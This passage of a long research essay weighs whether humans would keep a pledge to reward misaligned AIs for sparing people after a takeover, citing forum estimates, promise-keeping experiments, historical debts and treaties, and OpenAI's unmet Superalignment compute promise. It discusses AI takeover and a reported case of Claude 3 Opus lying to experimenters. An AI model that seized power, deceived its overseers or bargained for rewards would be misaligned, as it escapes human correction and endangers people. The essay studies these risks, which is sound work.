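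Finnveden's donors would be repaying an AI that had helped to save them. A merciful AI in another branch has no such claim on them, so one sympathiser in 1,000 seems rather optimistic for that AI. If only one person in 100,000 were sympathetic and each still gave 1/1,000, the total would be one part in a hundred million. Matolcsi thought an AI would lose at most that much by delaying its expansion for a year, so the payment would leave nothing extra to make mercy attractive.

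### Half of everything

Finnveden was much less hopeful about large offers. An AI that values all resources equally, and has a real chance of taking over, won't give up that chance for a millionth. Suppose humans sincerely offer such AIs half of all future resources. He guessed that there might be a 50% chance of humans following through, and that the AIs might halve this again because they would find it hard to trust what humans showed them. To the AIs, the offer is then worth

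0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

of the future, which he thought might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. Humans would lose a quarter of the future on average, and he was hesitant about making such an offer.

Volunteers can't keep a promise of this size on their own. If one person in 1,000 gave away everything, the AIs would get 0.1% of the total, not the 50% they were owed. Most people would have to agree, or a government would have to tax them. Finnveden's 50% is therefore a guess about what a whole civilization would do, whereas his millionth depends only on its most sympathetic members, because the reward for a merciful AI is small enough for volunteers to cover.

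### How few people it takes

In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi estimated how few volunteers he might need. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people would together own one part in a hundred million, and giving it all up would be enough to compensate an AI for a year's delay. He would rather offer one part in ten million, which would take 800 people giving everything, or eight million each giving 1/10,000 of their share. He expected to raise that much "quite easily".

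The figure of 80 assumes that alignment succeeds about half the time, and Matolcsi said he would need more people if it succeeds less often. Let *w* be the fraction of branches where it succeeds, and *d* the fraction of a universe that an AI loses by sparing humans. To compensate the AIs in all the other branches, survivors must give up a fraction

*d* × (1 − *w*) / *w*

of what they own. With *d* at one part in a hundred million, they need 80 people's shares if *w* is 50%, 720 if it is 10%, and about 7,900 if it is 1%. The last figure is just under a millionth of everything, so Finnveden's donors could still cover it. If alignment succeeds in only one branch in a billion, the survivors would need about ten times everything they own. Matolcsi accepted that trade becomes difficult at those odds.

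Paul Christiano thought people would give up such amounts fairly readily. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on many odd goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. One part in ten million would be $10 million a year, which is still small for a civilization. But people spend money on gods and fictional characters because their own culture cares about them, and an AI in another branch would need somebody to advocate for it.

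In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that payment could happen even if nearly all survivors in other branches have better uses for their resources. He says "a tiny fraction of entities" could be enough if they spent a reasonable part of what they had. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that somebody with power will care about human survival, though the AI must also care about being paid in this way. He estimates that a patient AI would probably lose well under a billionth of its resources by sparing humans, which is less than a tenth of Matolcsi's upper limit.

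Greenblatt's "entities" include aliens and their AIs as well as humans. In the discussion with Matolcsi and Soares, he supposed that evolved life controls 1% of the multiverse's resources and would use a millionth of that share to save others from being killed, or one hundred-millionth of the total. He added that he was predicting what people would do, not saying what they should do. Soares was willing to assume the 1% but doubted the millionth, because he expected aliens to use their resources to rescue their own kind first.

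### What has to be true of the future

The argument that a few volunteers would be enough depends on three conditions. Many people must own a share of the resources, they must be free to spend it on an AI's goals, and they must not all come to believe that paying is wrong or pointless. Finnveden assumes the first when he expects power to be spread widely. Matolcsi states the other two, and says that a future with no dissenting faction, or one where dissenters couldn't act, "doesn't sound very Glorious" to him. He gives a future with diverse opinions and individual freedom "at least a decent chance".

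The table shows how Finnveden's millionth changes when one condition fails. In every row, a willing owner who is free to pay gives 1/1,000. Each owner has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing, except in the last row.

| The future | Willing owners | Share paid to AIs |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 8 million out of 8 billion | One millionth |
| A hundred people own everything | About a 90% chance of none | Usually nothing; one part in 100,000 if one owner is willing |
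| The law forbids spending on AIs' goals | 8 million, but they can't pay | Nothing |
| Views converge until one person in a billion is willing | 8 | One trillionth |

Concentrated ownership leaves the average payment at a millionth but makes each civilization's payment a gamble. An early AI's payment would depend on the hundred owners in its own world. The risk might matter less to an AI in another branch, because it could trade with a great many surviving civilizations, some of which would have a generous owner. But this assumes that the people who end up owning the universe are as generous as everyone else, and those who got there by seizing power may well not be.

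A civilization might ban payment for well-meant reasons. Voters who had narrowly escaped a misaligned AI might refuse to let anyone give planets to another one, and even a law that only required majority approval would stop a minority of one in 1,000 from paying. A civilization might also forbid simulations of conscious people on moral grounds, which could prevent Matolcsi's test while leaving people free to make paperclips for AIs elsewhere. Some AIs want things that volunteers can't provide on their own. Finnveden mentions an AI that wants control over every future copy of itself, or wants its original data centre to go on recording high rewards forever. Sympathisers would need the cooperation of the company that built the AI.

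More has been published on whether people's moral views will converge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people probably won't all arrive at the same view, even with superintelligent advisers. People now agree on goods such as health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose, but that agreement may break down once everybody has plenty of them. Some agreement also comes from people conforming to avoid trouble. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred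 miles.

If that is right, the survivors are unlikely to refuse unanimously, and among billions of people with different views, some could easily want to pay. But variety alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Forethought also observes that much past moral progress came from groups that protested and went on strike on their own behalf, which neither chickens nor an AI in another branch can do. Matolcsi hopes that people who lived through the danger and remember being afraid for their families will want to pay, which is plausible as long as they are alive and haven't changed too much.

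A failure of any condition could affect all the volunteers at once, so having billions of potential donors is less reassuring than it sounds. If each of the three conditions independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 51%, however many people there are. Those odds would still be good enough for an AI offered Matolcsi's ten planets, even if it estimated only a 20% chance that it was being simulated.

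### What the other percentages measure

Greenblatt's best-known figures cover both an AI that expects payment from aliens and one that simply cares a little about people. Redwood Research published his guess that a misaligned AI that takes over is perhaps 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He thought there was about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. When a reader asked how much came from trade and how much from the AI's own kindness, he said maybe 60% and 40%, but added that he didn't really know.

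Another reader shared many of his intuitions, but gave about a 1% chance to trade with human branches that solved alignment and 5–10% to dealings with aliens. The 1% is low mainly because the reader, like Soares, expected surviving branches to be too rare to offer much. Raising the chance that survivors keep a promise would therefore hardly change the estimate.

At the end of his exchange with Soares, Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely to save people than anything resembling a contract. He still gave deals in which civilizations insure one another against failure maybe a 35% chance of mattering, which he called a wild guess. Soares was sceptical of the whole scheme, but he hoped that a successful humanity would buy back aliens whose own AIs had conquered them, and he expected it to do so partly out of kindness. If so, people who had never heard of the pledge could pay an AI for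 sparing its makers.

Oliver Habryka made a more hopeful guess, but mainly about rewarding people who had helped. He thought it about 70% likely that, if humanity comes through safely, future civilizations will spend a decent amount of resources on rewarding past behaviour. When asked about paying to save humans in other branches, he wasn't sure he would want to, since he might prefer to recreate Earth in his own universe. His 70% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a merciful AI gets its planets.

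All these estimates can change quickly. Under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first put the chance that an AI takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50%, partly because of arguments about trade. After thinking a bit more, he said it was closer to a third, and a later note lowered it to perhaps 20%.

The guesses are not independent either. Most of these people write about AI risk for the same small set of websites, and Finnveden thanked Greenblatt and Shlegeris, among others, for comments on his work. Matolcsi invited readers worried about AI to promise a contribution or at least mark their agreement, but those who respond are likely to be unusually willing to pay. The sample includes no heads of government or owners of AI companies, who might control most of the resources, and almost everyone in it was already interested in acausal trade. Everyone in it also still faces the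 risk from AI, and people who had been safe for a million years might answer differently.

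## Experiments on keeping promises when nothing more can be gained

Economists have measured how often people keep promises to strangers they will never deal with again. The experiments involve small sums and short waits, but they show what people did when they could easily have broken their word.

### Guilt and keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied a game that two strangers play once. Player A first decides whether to take part. If she stays out, each player gets $5. If she takes part, player B can either keep $14 and leave her nothing, or share. If he shares, he gets $10 and she gets $12, unless a die lands on one, in which case he still gets $10 but she gets nothing. So if A takes part and gets nothing, she never learns whether B refused to share or the die landed on one.

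When the players could not communicate, 44% of Bs chose to share. The rate rose to 67% when B could first send A a note. In a second version, where staying out paid each player $7, notes raised the rate from 25% to 49%. Across the two versions, 48 of the Bs who could write promised to share, and 38 of them did (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who did not promise (33%). Letting A write to B instead made no real difference.

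Part of that gap may exist only because people who already intend to share are more willing to promise to. Ismayilov and Potters tested this in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* with a treatment in which players could send messages but not promises. Average cooperation did not fall.

Charness and Dufwenberg's own explanation is guilt. Let *t* be how likely B thinks A considers it that he will share, and let *g* be how sensitive he is to guilt. Sharing is worth $10 to A on average (five-sixths of $12), so a B who keeps the money believes he leaves her 10*t* dollars short of what she expected. He shares if

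14 − 10 × *g* × *t* < 10, or *g* × *t* > 0.4.

A promise raises A's hopes, and B knows this, so he would feel worse about keeping the money. The players' guesses fit this explanation. In the $5 version with notes, Bs who shared guessed that As had put the chance of sharing at 73% on average, while Bs who kept the money guessed 45%. But people who intend to share may assume that others expect them to. They may also keep promises because they want to keep their word, whatever anyone expects.

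### Honouring someone else's promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate the two motives. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, play eight rounds, each with a different partner. In each round, two students exchanged short messages, and then a computer randomly picked one of them to be the *dictator*, who decides how to divide the money. The dictator could keep €14, or take €10 and give the other student a five-in-six chance of €12. Most students used the messages to promise each other to share.

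The random draw makes this game unusually similar to the survivors' situation. Before the draw, each student can expect €10 if both would share and €7 if both would keep the money. Once a student knows she is the dictator, sharing only makes her €4 poorer. Her promise has gained her nothing, because she would have won the draw without it.

Before the dictators chose, the computer gave half of them a new partner, who had exchanged messages with someone else. The dictators knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier messages, which nearly all of them did. The partners did not know about the switch, so those who had received a promise had no reason to lower their expectations. The table shows how often dictators shared, with the number of decisions in brackets.

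| | Same partner | New partner, with a promise from someone else | New partner, with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator had promised to share | 73% (309) | 54% (238) | 52% (56) |
| Dictator had not promised | 52% (75) | 54% (56) | 56% (34) |

Dictators usually kept their own promises, but a promise someone else had made to their new partner had almost no effect on them, even though they knew the partner was hopeful. On a scale from 0 to 1, dictators who had made a promise estimated their partner's expectations at 0.80 if they had promised that partner themselves and at 0.76 if someone else had. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, and that guilt at disappointing others cannot explain the effect of promises.

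The dictators most like survivors born after the pledge are those who had promised nothing and met a partner someone else had made a promise to. They shared 54% of the time, and just as often with partners who had received no promise. This rate doesn't show how many survivors would keep the pledge, because many people will give up €4 so that a fellow student gets €10 on average, even if they haven't promised anything. The survivors would have to give up ten planets for an AI to fill with paperclips.

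However, these dictators had received nothing from the student who made the promise and had no reason to think of his promises as theirs. Survivors would have inherited everything they own from the people who made the pledge, and might feel bound by it as citizens feel bound by an old treaty.

The pledge could also be kept without most people honouring it. On Finnveden's figures, one willing person in 1,000 might be enough, and Vanberg's experiment is far too small to detect such a minority. Among dictators with new partners, 159 of 294 (54%) shared when the partner had received a promise from someone else, and 48 of 90 (53%) shared when the partner had not. The margin of error on that difference is more than ten percentage points.

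A later experiment points the other way. In 2019, economists in Rome had 226 students play Charness and Dufwenberg's game, in which only B writes, and added Vanberg's switch of partners. Among Bs who had made a promise, 74% shared with the person they had promised, and 70% shared with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Only 59% shared with a new partner who had received no promise. These students seem to have cared about what their partners expected, regardless of who had made the promise.

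The Rome group suggests that two people who trade promises have something like an agreement, while a one-sided promise mainly raises hopes. In earlier work, members of the group kept Vanberg's two-way messages, changed only the odds of a switch, and got results that agreed with his.

If they are right, the Rome result is more relevant to a merciful AI, because humans publish the pledge and no AI replies to it. A deal between humans and an early misaligned AI looks more like Vanberg's exchange, so it would bind the negotiators much more than their successors. But the Bs in Rome whose choices differed in this way had all made a similar promise to someone else. They resemble Janna Thompson's citizens, who sign treaties of their own. Survivors who have never promised an AI anything may not feel the same.

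### What the survivors would be guilty about

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, changed what people expected without changing their partners. In their experiment, 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a game in which the dictator first sent a message. Chance then selected either a reliable device, which would let the dictator pay with probability 5/6, or an unreliable one, which would do so with probability 1/6. Both players learned which device was in use, so a recipient facing the unreliable device expected little. The dictators said how much they would give under each device if they turned out to be able to pay.

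Dictators who had promised gave an average of $7.08, of a possible $12, to recipients with high expectations and $6.48 to those with low ones. Among dictators who had not promised, the difference was not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that people feel guilty about disappointing an expectation only if their own promise supports it. They add that their experiment is not ideal for testing this, since people who promise may also be more prone to guilt.

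If people keep promises only because they dislike disappointing others, survivors who inherit the pledge might feel bound to pay any AI that expected a reward with some confidence, even though they had promised nothing themselves. By Charness and Dufwenberg's formula, B must be eight times as sensitive to guilt to choose sharing when B thinks A sees only a 10% chance of it as when B thinks she sees an 80% chance. Matolcsi's offer is generous enough that an AI might accept it while seeing little more than a 10% chance of payment. Such an AI would hardly be disappointed if nobody paid, so the survivors would have little to feel guilty about.

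If people mainly want to keep their own word, the pledge binds Matolcsi if he is still alive, but nobody born later. Ederer and Stremitzer's proposal implies the same, because later survivors did nothing to lead the AI to expect a reward. A civilization could ask each generation to repeat the promise, but generations born after the danger had passed would gain nothing by promising to give up planets, and many might refuse.

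It may also matter whether the other side ever finds out how much it gave up by relying on the promise. Sengupta and Vanberg (2022), in *Promise keeping and reliance damage*, imagine that Ann invests in Bob's pub because he promises to work hard. If the fund she would otherwise have bought does very well, Bob's laziness leaves her further behind where she would have been, and he may feel more obliged to keep his word. In their experiment, before deciding whether to treat Ann fairly, the participant in Bob's role learned how much she had given up. The participant in Ann's role found out afterwards in some treatments and never in others.

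The results suggest that people are more likely to keep a promise when the other person has given up more by relying on it, and that they do so to spare that person regret. An AI in another branch will never feel that regret, and a simulated AI will feel it only if the survivors tell it the truth.

### Secrecy, larger sums and longer waits

People in a laboratory might keep promises because an experimenter is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun of Charness and Dufwenberg's game under a double-blind procedure, which was meant to keep the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

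*Promises on the go* (2023) tested whether people keep promises in secret, at a German university cafeteria. Students could take €1 with no conditions, or €4 if they promised to put €2 in a sealed envelope and leave it at the exit. Nobody could trace an envelope to a student. Of those who promised, 63% returned at least €2, compared with 22% in a group that could take the €4 without promising anything. In a second experiment, students took €3 and a stamp and promised to post an anonymous card within a week, and 54% of the cards arrived on time.

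The largest study, *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* (Woike and Kanngiesser, 2019), tested 4,453 online workers in the United States. In the first experiment, workers could take 5 cents, or take 15 cents and promise to give 5 back at the end of a survey. Workers who meant to cheat also had a reason to promise, so those who promised were not simply the honest ones. About 95% of those who promised returned the money, compared with 33% of those who were only told that they could. When workers got no reminder of their promise, and in some versions played a game that hid who had broken it, between 61% and 74% still paid.

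Woike and Kanngiesser also multiplied the stakes by ten. Among workers who understood the task, 98% kept a promise to return 10 cents and 89% kept a promise to return a dollar. They regard the effect of stakes as negligible, which is fair for sums of this size. But the result gives little idea of what would happen if the stakes were planets, since even a drop of a few points for each tenfold increase would add up over so many increases.

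A more basic difference is that these workers came out ahead even if they kept their word. Someone who promised and repaid ended up with 10 cents, compared with 5 for someone who refused to promise. Charness and Dufwenberg's Bs likewise earned more by winning A's trust and sharing than they would have if A had stayed out. All these promises pass Gauthier's test, which the pledge fails unless the survivors count the people in other branches. Vanberg's dictators are a better comparison because, after the draw, their own promise had brought them nothing. Even so, 73% of them kept it.

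Woike and Kanngiesser asked other workers to guess how many people had kept their promises, and paid them for accuracy. The workers guessed 58% for a group in which 95% had paid, but their guess for people who had promised nothing was close, at 30% against a true figure of 33%. People seem to understand how tempting money is but underestimate how much a promise counters that temptation. A misaligned AI that had learned from human writing what to expect might make the same mistake and reject a pledge that the survivors would have honoured.

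Delay has mattered little so far. In *The Persistent Power of Promises*, Ederer and Schneider (2018) had 707 students in Zurich and at Yale play a version of Charness and Dufwenberg's game with larger sums. Some Bs decided at once, some within a day of leaving the laboratory, and some three weeks later. Bs chose to share 55% to 58% of the time when players could communicate, and 35% to 38% of the time when they could not. The length of the wait made no significant difference in either case.

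Ederer and Schneider had wondered whether a delay would weaken promises, partly because Derek Parfit argued that a promise binds us less as we lose our psychological connection to the self who made it. A student loses hardly any of that connection in three weeks, but someone a million years old, who has perhaps redesigned her own mind several times, may have lost nearly all of it.

### An instinct formed in small groups

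In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss why people keep promises after the other side has nothing left to offer. A good reputation is useful, but its rewards come late, and evolution could not easily produce genes that made people honest only when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to produce. If they are right, the worker who returns a dollar to a stranger is acting on an instinct that suited small groups whose members met every day.

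They use this account to argue that a superintelligent AI would not keep a promise to humans. AI training works differently from evolution and is unlikely to produce the same shortcut, and an AI that has all the power has no practical reason to keep its word. Under the pledge, humans are the ones who have won and owe the reward, and they do have the instinct to keep promises, at least to begin with.

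Yudkowsky and Soares also give reasons to doubt how far promise-keeping extends. Nearly every known culture has some notion of a promise, but not every culture expects its members to keep deals with strangers or foreigners. Honour often fails when one side has become much more powerful than the other. And most adults feel no duty to keep promises they made at the age of four. Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing an AI that makes a promise while it is young, but the comparison applies just as well to a young civilization. It is close to Wei Dai's example of the child who vows to buy comics. The survivors would be keeping a promise to an AI in another branch, which is about as foreign as anyone could be and which they have no reason to fear.

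Survivors who accepted this evolutionary explanation might decide that their sense of honour was an accident and remove it, but they could also keep it. Evolution probably also gave people their love for their children, and hardly anyone who learns this wants to stop loving them. The survivors' choice would depend on whether they liked being people with a sense of honour, and an experiment with today's students can't show that.

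Agents can cooperate without a sense of honour if each can check what the other will do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote a program called FairBot that reads another program's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A newly powerful AI can't check the survivors in this way, so it would have to rely on something less certain than proof.

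### Deals with AI systems

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on AI welfare at Anthropic, reported on an offer they had made to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, they wanted to know whether the model would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it did not want to do. In one version, the model could object directly to Fish. In another, objecting could also earn up to $4,000 for causes it chose. When they offered a deal, the model took it more than 75% of the time. The money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to be heard by Fish did.

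Greenblatt and Fish then donated the $4,000. They kept a promise to an AI that could not have sued them, and that sort of AI might one day be owed a much larger payment. But they had a reputation with later AIs to protect, and they were already unusually interested in keeping promises to AIs. The experiment shows that some people will pay such a debt when it is small and recent, so it is relevant mainly to early misaligned AIs.

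But Transformer points out that researchers lie to AIs all the time, often by placing a model in an invented situation to see what it will do. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told the publication that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing that they are misaligned, so AIs will be quite wary of offers. After seeing many false offers, a model can't easily tell when one is sincere.

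In the far future, aligned AIs may decide whether to give the promised reward. They would not need to value promise-keeping themselves, since they would give the reward if the humans they serve would want the promise kept. If their makers had instead trained them to value keeping promises in itself, much would depend on whose promises they regarded as their own. By the time the reward was due, many newer models would probably have replaced the one that first agreed to the pledge. Each would be in the position of a dictator in Vanberg's experiment whose partner had received a promise from someone else.

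Researchers could test this today by having a language model that has nothing more to gain decide whether to honour an earlier model's promise. A model that kept such promises every time might only be imitating how honourable people write. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason, and that the habit will fail as AIs become much more intelligent. If they are right, then even if today's models kept every promise, a misaligned AI would learn very little from that about the minds that would one day decide whether to give it ten planets.

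## How states, companies and AI developers have treated old promises

The promises in economists' experiments involved small sums and came due within minutes or weeks. Governments have made much larger promises that came due decades or centuries later, long after they had got what they wanted in return. They kept some and broke others, often depending on what the people they owed could do about it.

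### Debts that outlived their purpose

Between February and July 2015, Britain paid off its last eight *perpetual bonds*, which pay interest indefinitely and have no repayment deadline. The UK Debt Management Office's *Redemption of 2¾% Annuities, 2½% Annuities, 2½% Consolidated Stock* (2015) lists all eight, which total £2,589 million. Three-quarters of that was 3½% War Loan, which the Office traces to money Britain borrowed in 1917 to fight the First World War.

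Some of the remaining debt was much older. According to the Treasury's announcement, *Repayment of £2.6 billion historical debt to be completed by government* (2015), it dated back to the collapse of the South Sea Company in 1720 and to the Slavery Abolition Act, under which Britain borrowed to compensate slave owners. The enslaved people, who most deserved the money, got nothing because they had no recognised claim.

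Britain never had to return the principal on these loans, and it chose to do so when it could borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Interest on War Loan came to about £68 million a year. *War Loan called. Yay. Quick thoughts…* (2014), a post on the investors' blog Bond Vigilantes, put the saving from redeeming it at around £15 million a year, which implies that the government could replace it with debt at about 2.7%. Britain's payment of interest for so long after the war is better evidence of good faith than the repayment, although inflation had made the interest much easier to pay by destroying most of its value.

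A Dutch bond now at Yale University still pays interest after more than 370 years. Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst explain in *Infinity has a price* that in 1648 a water board, the local body that maintained a dike along the river Lek, took 1,000 guilders from the churchman Niclaes de Meijer. It promised 50 guilders a year forever to him or whoever held the bond after him. The board spent the money on piers to protect a bend in the river, and its successor still maintains them. The board paid in full even in 1810, when the Dutch state defaulted after France annexed the country.

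In 2015 a Yale curator visited the board's successor and collected 12 years of interest. *A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age* reports the amount as €136.20, which is probably right, though Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst give €132. A cut in the seventeenth century had halved the interest to 25 guilders a year, or about €11.35, which comes to €136.20 over 12 years. The board originally had good reasons to pay, since it could raise taxes to do so and would need to borrow again when the river next damaged the dike. Today it would be odd to refuse, because the sum is so small and paying it makes such a good story.

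The United States paid its last Civil War pension in 2020, 155 years after the war ended. The last recipient, Irene Triplett, received $73.13 a month, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Last American to collect Civil War pension*. Her father had left the Confederate army to join the Union's, and he was in his eighties when she was born in 1930. She qualified as the helpless adult child of a veteran because she had cognitive impairments. She died on May 31, 2020, according to AARP's *Last American to Collect a Civil War Pension Dies at 90*.

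By then, nobody who had needed her father's help was alive. But Union veterans and their families had been a large block of voters, and Congress repeatedly made their pensions more generous, until they took up about two-fifths of the federal budget in the early 1890s. After most of those voters died, the remaining pensions were a legal entitlement and cost too little for anyone to bother repealing them.

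### Why governments repay

Governments are hard to sue, since they make the laws and command the police. The economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz argued in 1981 that they repay because they will want to borrow again. Suppose repaying costs *D* now, and a good credit record is worth *b* a year from next year onwards. If the government values a benefit next year at a fraction δ of the same benefit today, it should repay when

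*D* < δ*b* / (1 − δ).

If δ is 0.95 and good credit is worth £1 billion a year, the government should be willing to repay up to £19 billion.

Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff objected in 1989 that *b* may be much smaller than it looks. A country that defaults when its debts are large can invest the money it would have repaid and draw on it in bad years, so it no longer needs lenders. They concluded that a reputation for repaying can't support foreign lending unless lenders can also harm the country directly, such as by disrupting its trade. Their argument assumes that someone abroad will still look after a defaulter's savings.

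A surviving civilization would need lenders even less than the country in Bulow and Rogoff's model does. An AI in another branch can't refuse it a loan or disrupt its trade, so *b* is zero for that debt, and the civilization has no need to hand over even one planet to protect its credit. For a debt to an early misaligned AI, *b* can be above zero, because later AIs may hear of a default.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes how a state can make it hard for itself to default. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying the bankers who had lent to him. After the revolution of 1688, the English Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise money, many members of Parliament came from the classes that lent to the government, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. People became far more willing to lend. Government debt rose from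 about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s.

Other scholars give the constitution less credit. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after 1688, which suggests that lenders waited to see whether it would repay. David Stasavage argued that much depended on whether the Whigs, who had close ties to the lenders, controlled Parliament. If these scholars are right, good institutions may not be enough to make a pledge to reward AIs believable. An AI that has just taken over can't watch the survivors for a few decades before deciding whether to trust them, and no party in their parliament will represent it unless some of them take up its cause.

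Whether Britain kept paying its First World War debts depended heavily on who had lent the money. It had also borrowed from the US government, and in 1934 it stopped paying with about $4.4 billion outstanding and never resumed. It had excuses, including that its own wartime debtors had stopped paying, but it continued to pay its bondholders at home, who could vote and whose savings the Treasury would need again.

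Defaulting made it harder for Britain to borrow from Americans. A US law of 1934 barred them from making private loans to governments in default, and Britain was short of dollars when the Second World War began. A state can be wrong to think it no longer needs a creditor. That risk might give cautious survivors a reason to keep promises that other civilizations can observe.

### Promises to people with less power

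In July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt called the army of the Philippines, then an American possession, into US service. More than 250,000 Filipinos fought on the American side and expected the same benefits as other veterans. In February 1946, with Japan defeated and Philippine independence only months away, Congress passed the Rescission Act, which declared that their service did not count as active service in the US forces for most purposes. President Harry Truman signed it but said the country still had a moral obligation to them.

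Congress did not offer general compensation until 2009, when it provided a single payment of $15,000 to each surviving veteran who was a US citizen and $9,000 to each who was not. The department that paid them also paid Irene Triplett her $73.13. Most of the men had died by then. Many of the survivors had moved to the United States and become citizens, and they had senators to argue for them, so even this late payment came partly because they could vote.

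In 1868, after a war that the Sioux had largely won, the United States made a treaty that reserved land for them, including the Black Hills. It agreed not to take any of the land back unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed. Prospectors found gold in the hills in 1874, and three years later Congress took them with the signatures of about a tenth of the men. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could break treaties with Native nations. The Sioux could not bring their claim to court until Congress passed a special law in 1920. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to them of $17.1 million plus interest since 1877, which came to more than $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

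The United States has kept part of another treaty, signed in 1794. For over two centuries it has sent cloth every year to the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois), which costs it little. But it also promised never to claim the land of the Seneca, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, and in the 1960s it built the Kinzua Dam, whose reservoir flooded about 10,000 acres of that land. The Seneca sued and lost.

A 2009 law offered visas to Afghans who had interpreted for American forces and were in danger because of that work. Congress later told officials to process applications within nine months, but many took years, and in 2019 a federal judge ruled that the delays were unreasonable. Tens of thousands of applicants were still in Afghanistan when the last American troops left in August 2021. Many got out afterwards, partly because American veterans who had served with them lobbied and raised money. In November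 2025, after the authorities accused an Afghan evacuee of shooting two National Guard members in Washington, the State Department stopped issuing visas to anyone with an Afghan passport. A surviving civilization might likewise hold one AI's betrayal against all the others.

| Promise | What the payee could do when payment was due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on British war bonds | Vote, sue, refuse to lend again | Paid until redemption in 2015 |
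| British war debt to the United States | Restrict new loans | Unpaid since 1934 |
| Dutch water board bond | Sue, refuse to lend again | Still paid, at half the original rate |
| Civil War pensions | Vote, claim under a statute | Paid until 2020 |
| Filipino veterans' benefits | Very little until many became citizens | Mostly withdrawn in 1946, partly paid in 2009 |
| The Black Hills | Nothing in court until 1920 | Land taken in 1877, money awarded in 1980 |
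| Visas for Afghan interpreters | Sue, rely on American veterans | Late for many, never for others |

### Paying without pressure

Much less of this good record would remain without lenders, courts and voters. Truman felt enough moral obligation to mention it when he signed the law, but not enough to veto the bill. The yearly cloth for the Haudenosaunee is better evidence that obligation can matter without such pressure, because no election depends on it. Donations from Ireland in 2020 are also better evidence. When Covid-19 hit the Navajo and Hopi nations hard, many people in Ireland gave to a relief fund for them, and donors recalled that members of the Choctaw Nation had sent money to Ireland in 1847, during the famine.

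The Irish donors had made no promise, and they gave to people other than the Choctaw. Only a small minority of the population gave, but that was enough. Finnveden's estimate of what sympathisers might pay an AI also needs only a small minority to contribute. But the Choctaw had helped out of kindness, only sixteen years after the US government began forcing them off their land, and the Irish enjoy telling the story. It would be harder to raise money for an AI that had conquered the Earth and refrained from killing everyone because it hoped to get ten planets in return.

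These cases don't show how often institutions keep old promises. People write about Yale's bond because it is extraordinary. Only about five of its kind are known to survive, and curators can't collect interest on bonds whose issuers disappeared. Broken promises can also vanish from the record, especially when the victims left no descendants or lawyers to complain. A list of famous cases could therefore make institutions look better or worse than they are.

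These cases are too few to separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of cost. The Black Hills had gold in them, and benefits for a quarter of a million Filipino veterans would have cost billions of dollars, whereas Irene Triplett's pension was only $877.56 a year. The payees who could not enforce their claims were often also the ones who were expensive to pay. Ten planets would be a tiny sacrifice for the survivors, so the pledge looks fairly safe if cost explains most of the broken promises, but very weak if lack of enforcement does.

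These cases show that an institution can keep paying long after everyone who made the promise has died, so the passage of time alone would not necessarily make the survivors default. But public acknowledgment doesn't guarantee payment, since a debt that the president publicly acknowledges can still go unpaid for 63 years.

### What AI developers promised about safety

The companies building advanced AI may have more influence than anyone else over whether the pledge is made and recorded, and they have made promises before. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. According to about six unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never received anything close to this, and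 managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the final year. That summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was still committed to giving at least 20% to safety work, but across the whole company rather than to that team alone. A promise of "ten planets" has the same weakness, because the survivors could pick ten that nobody else wanted.

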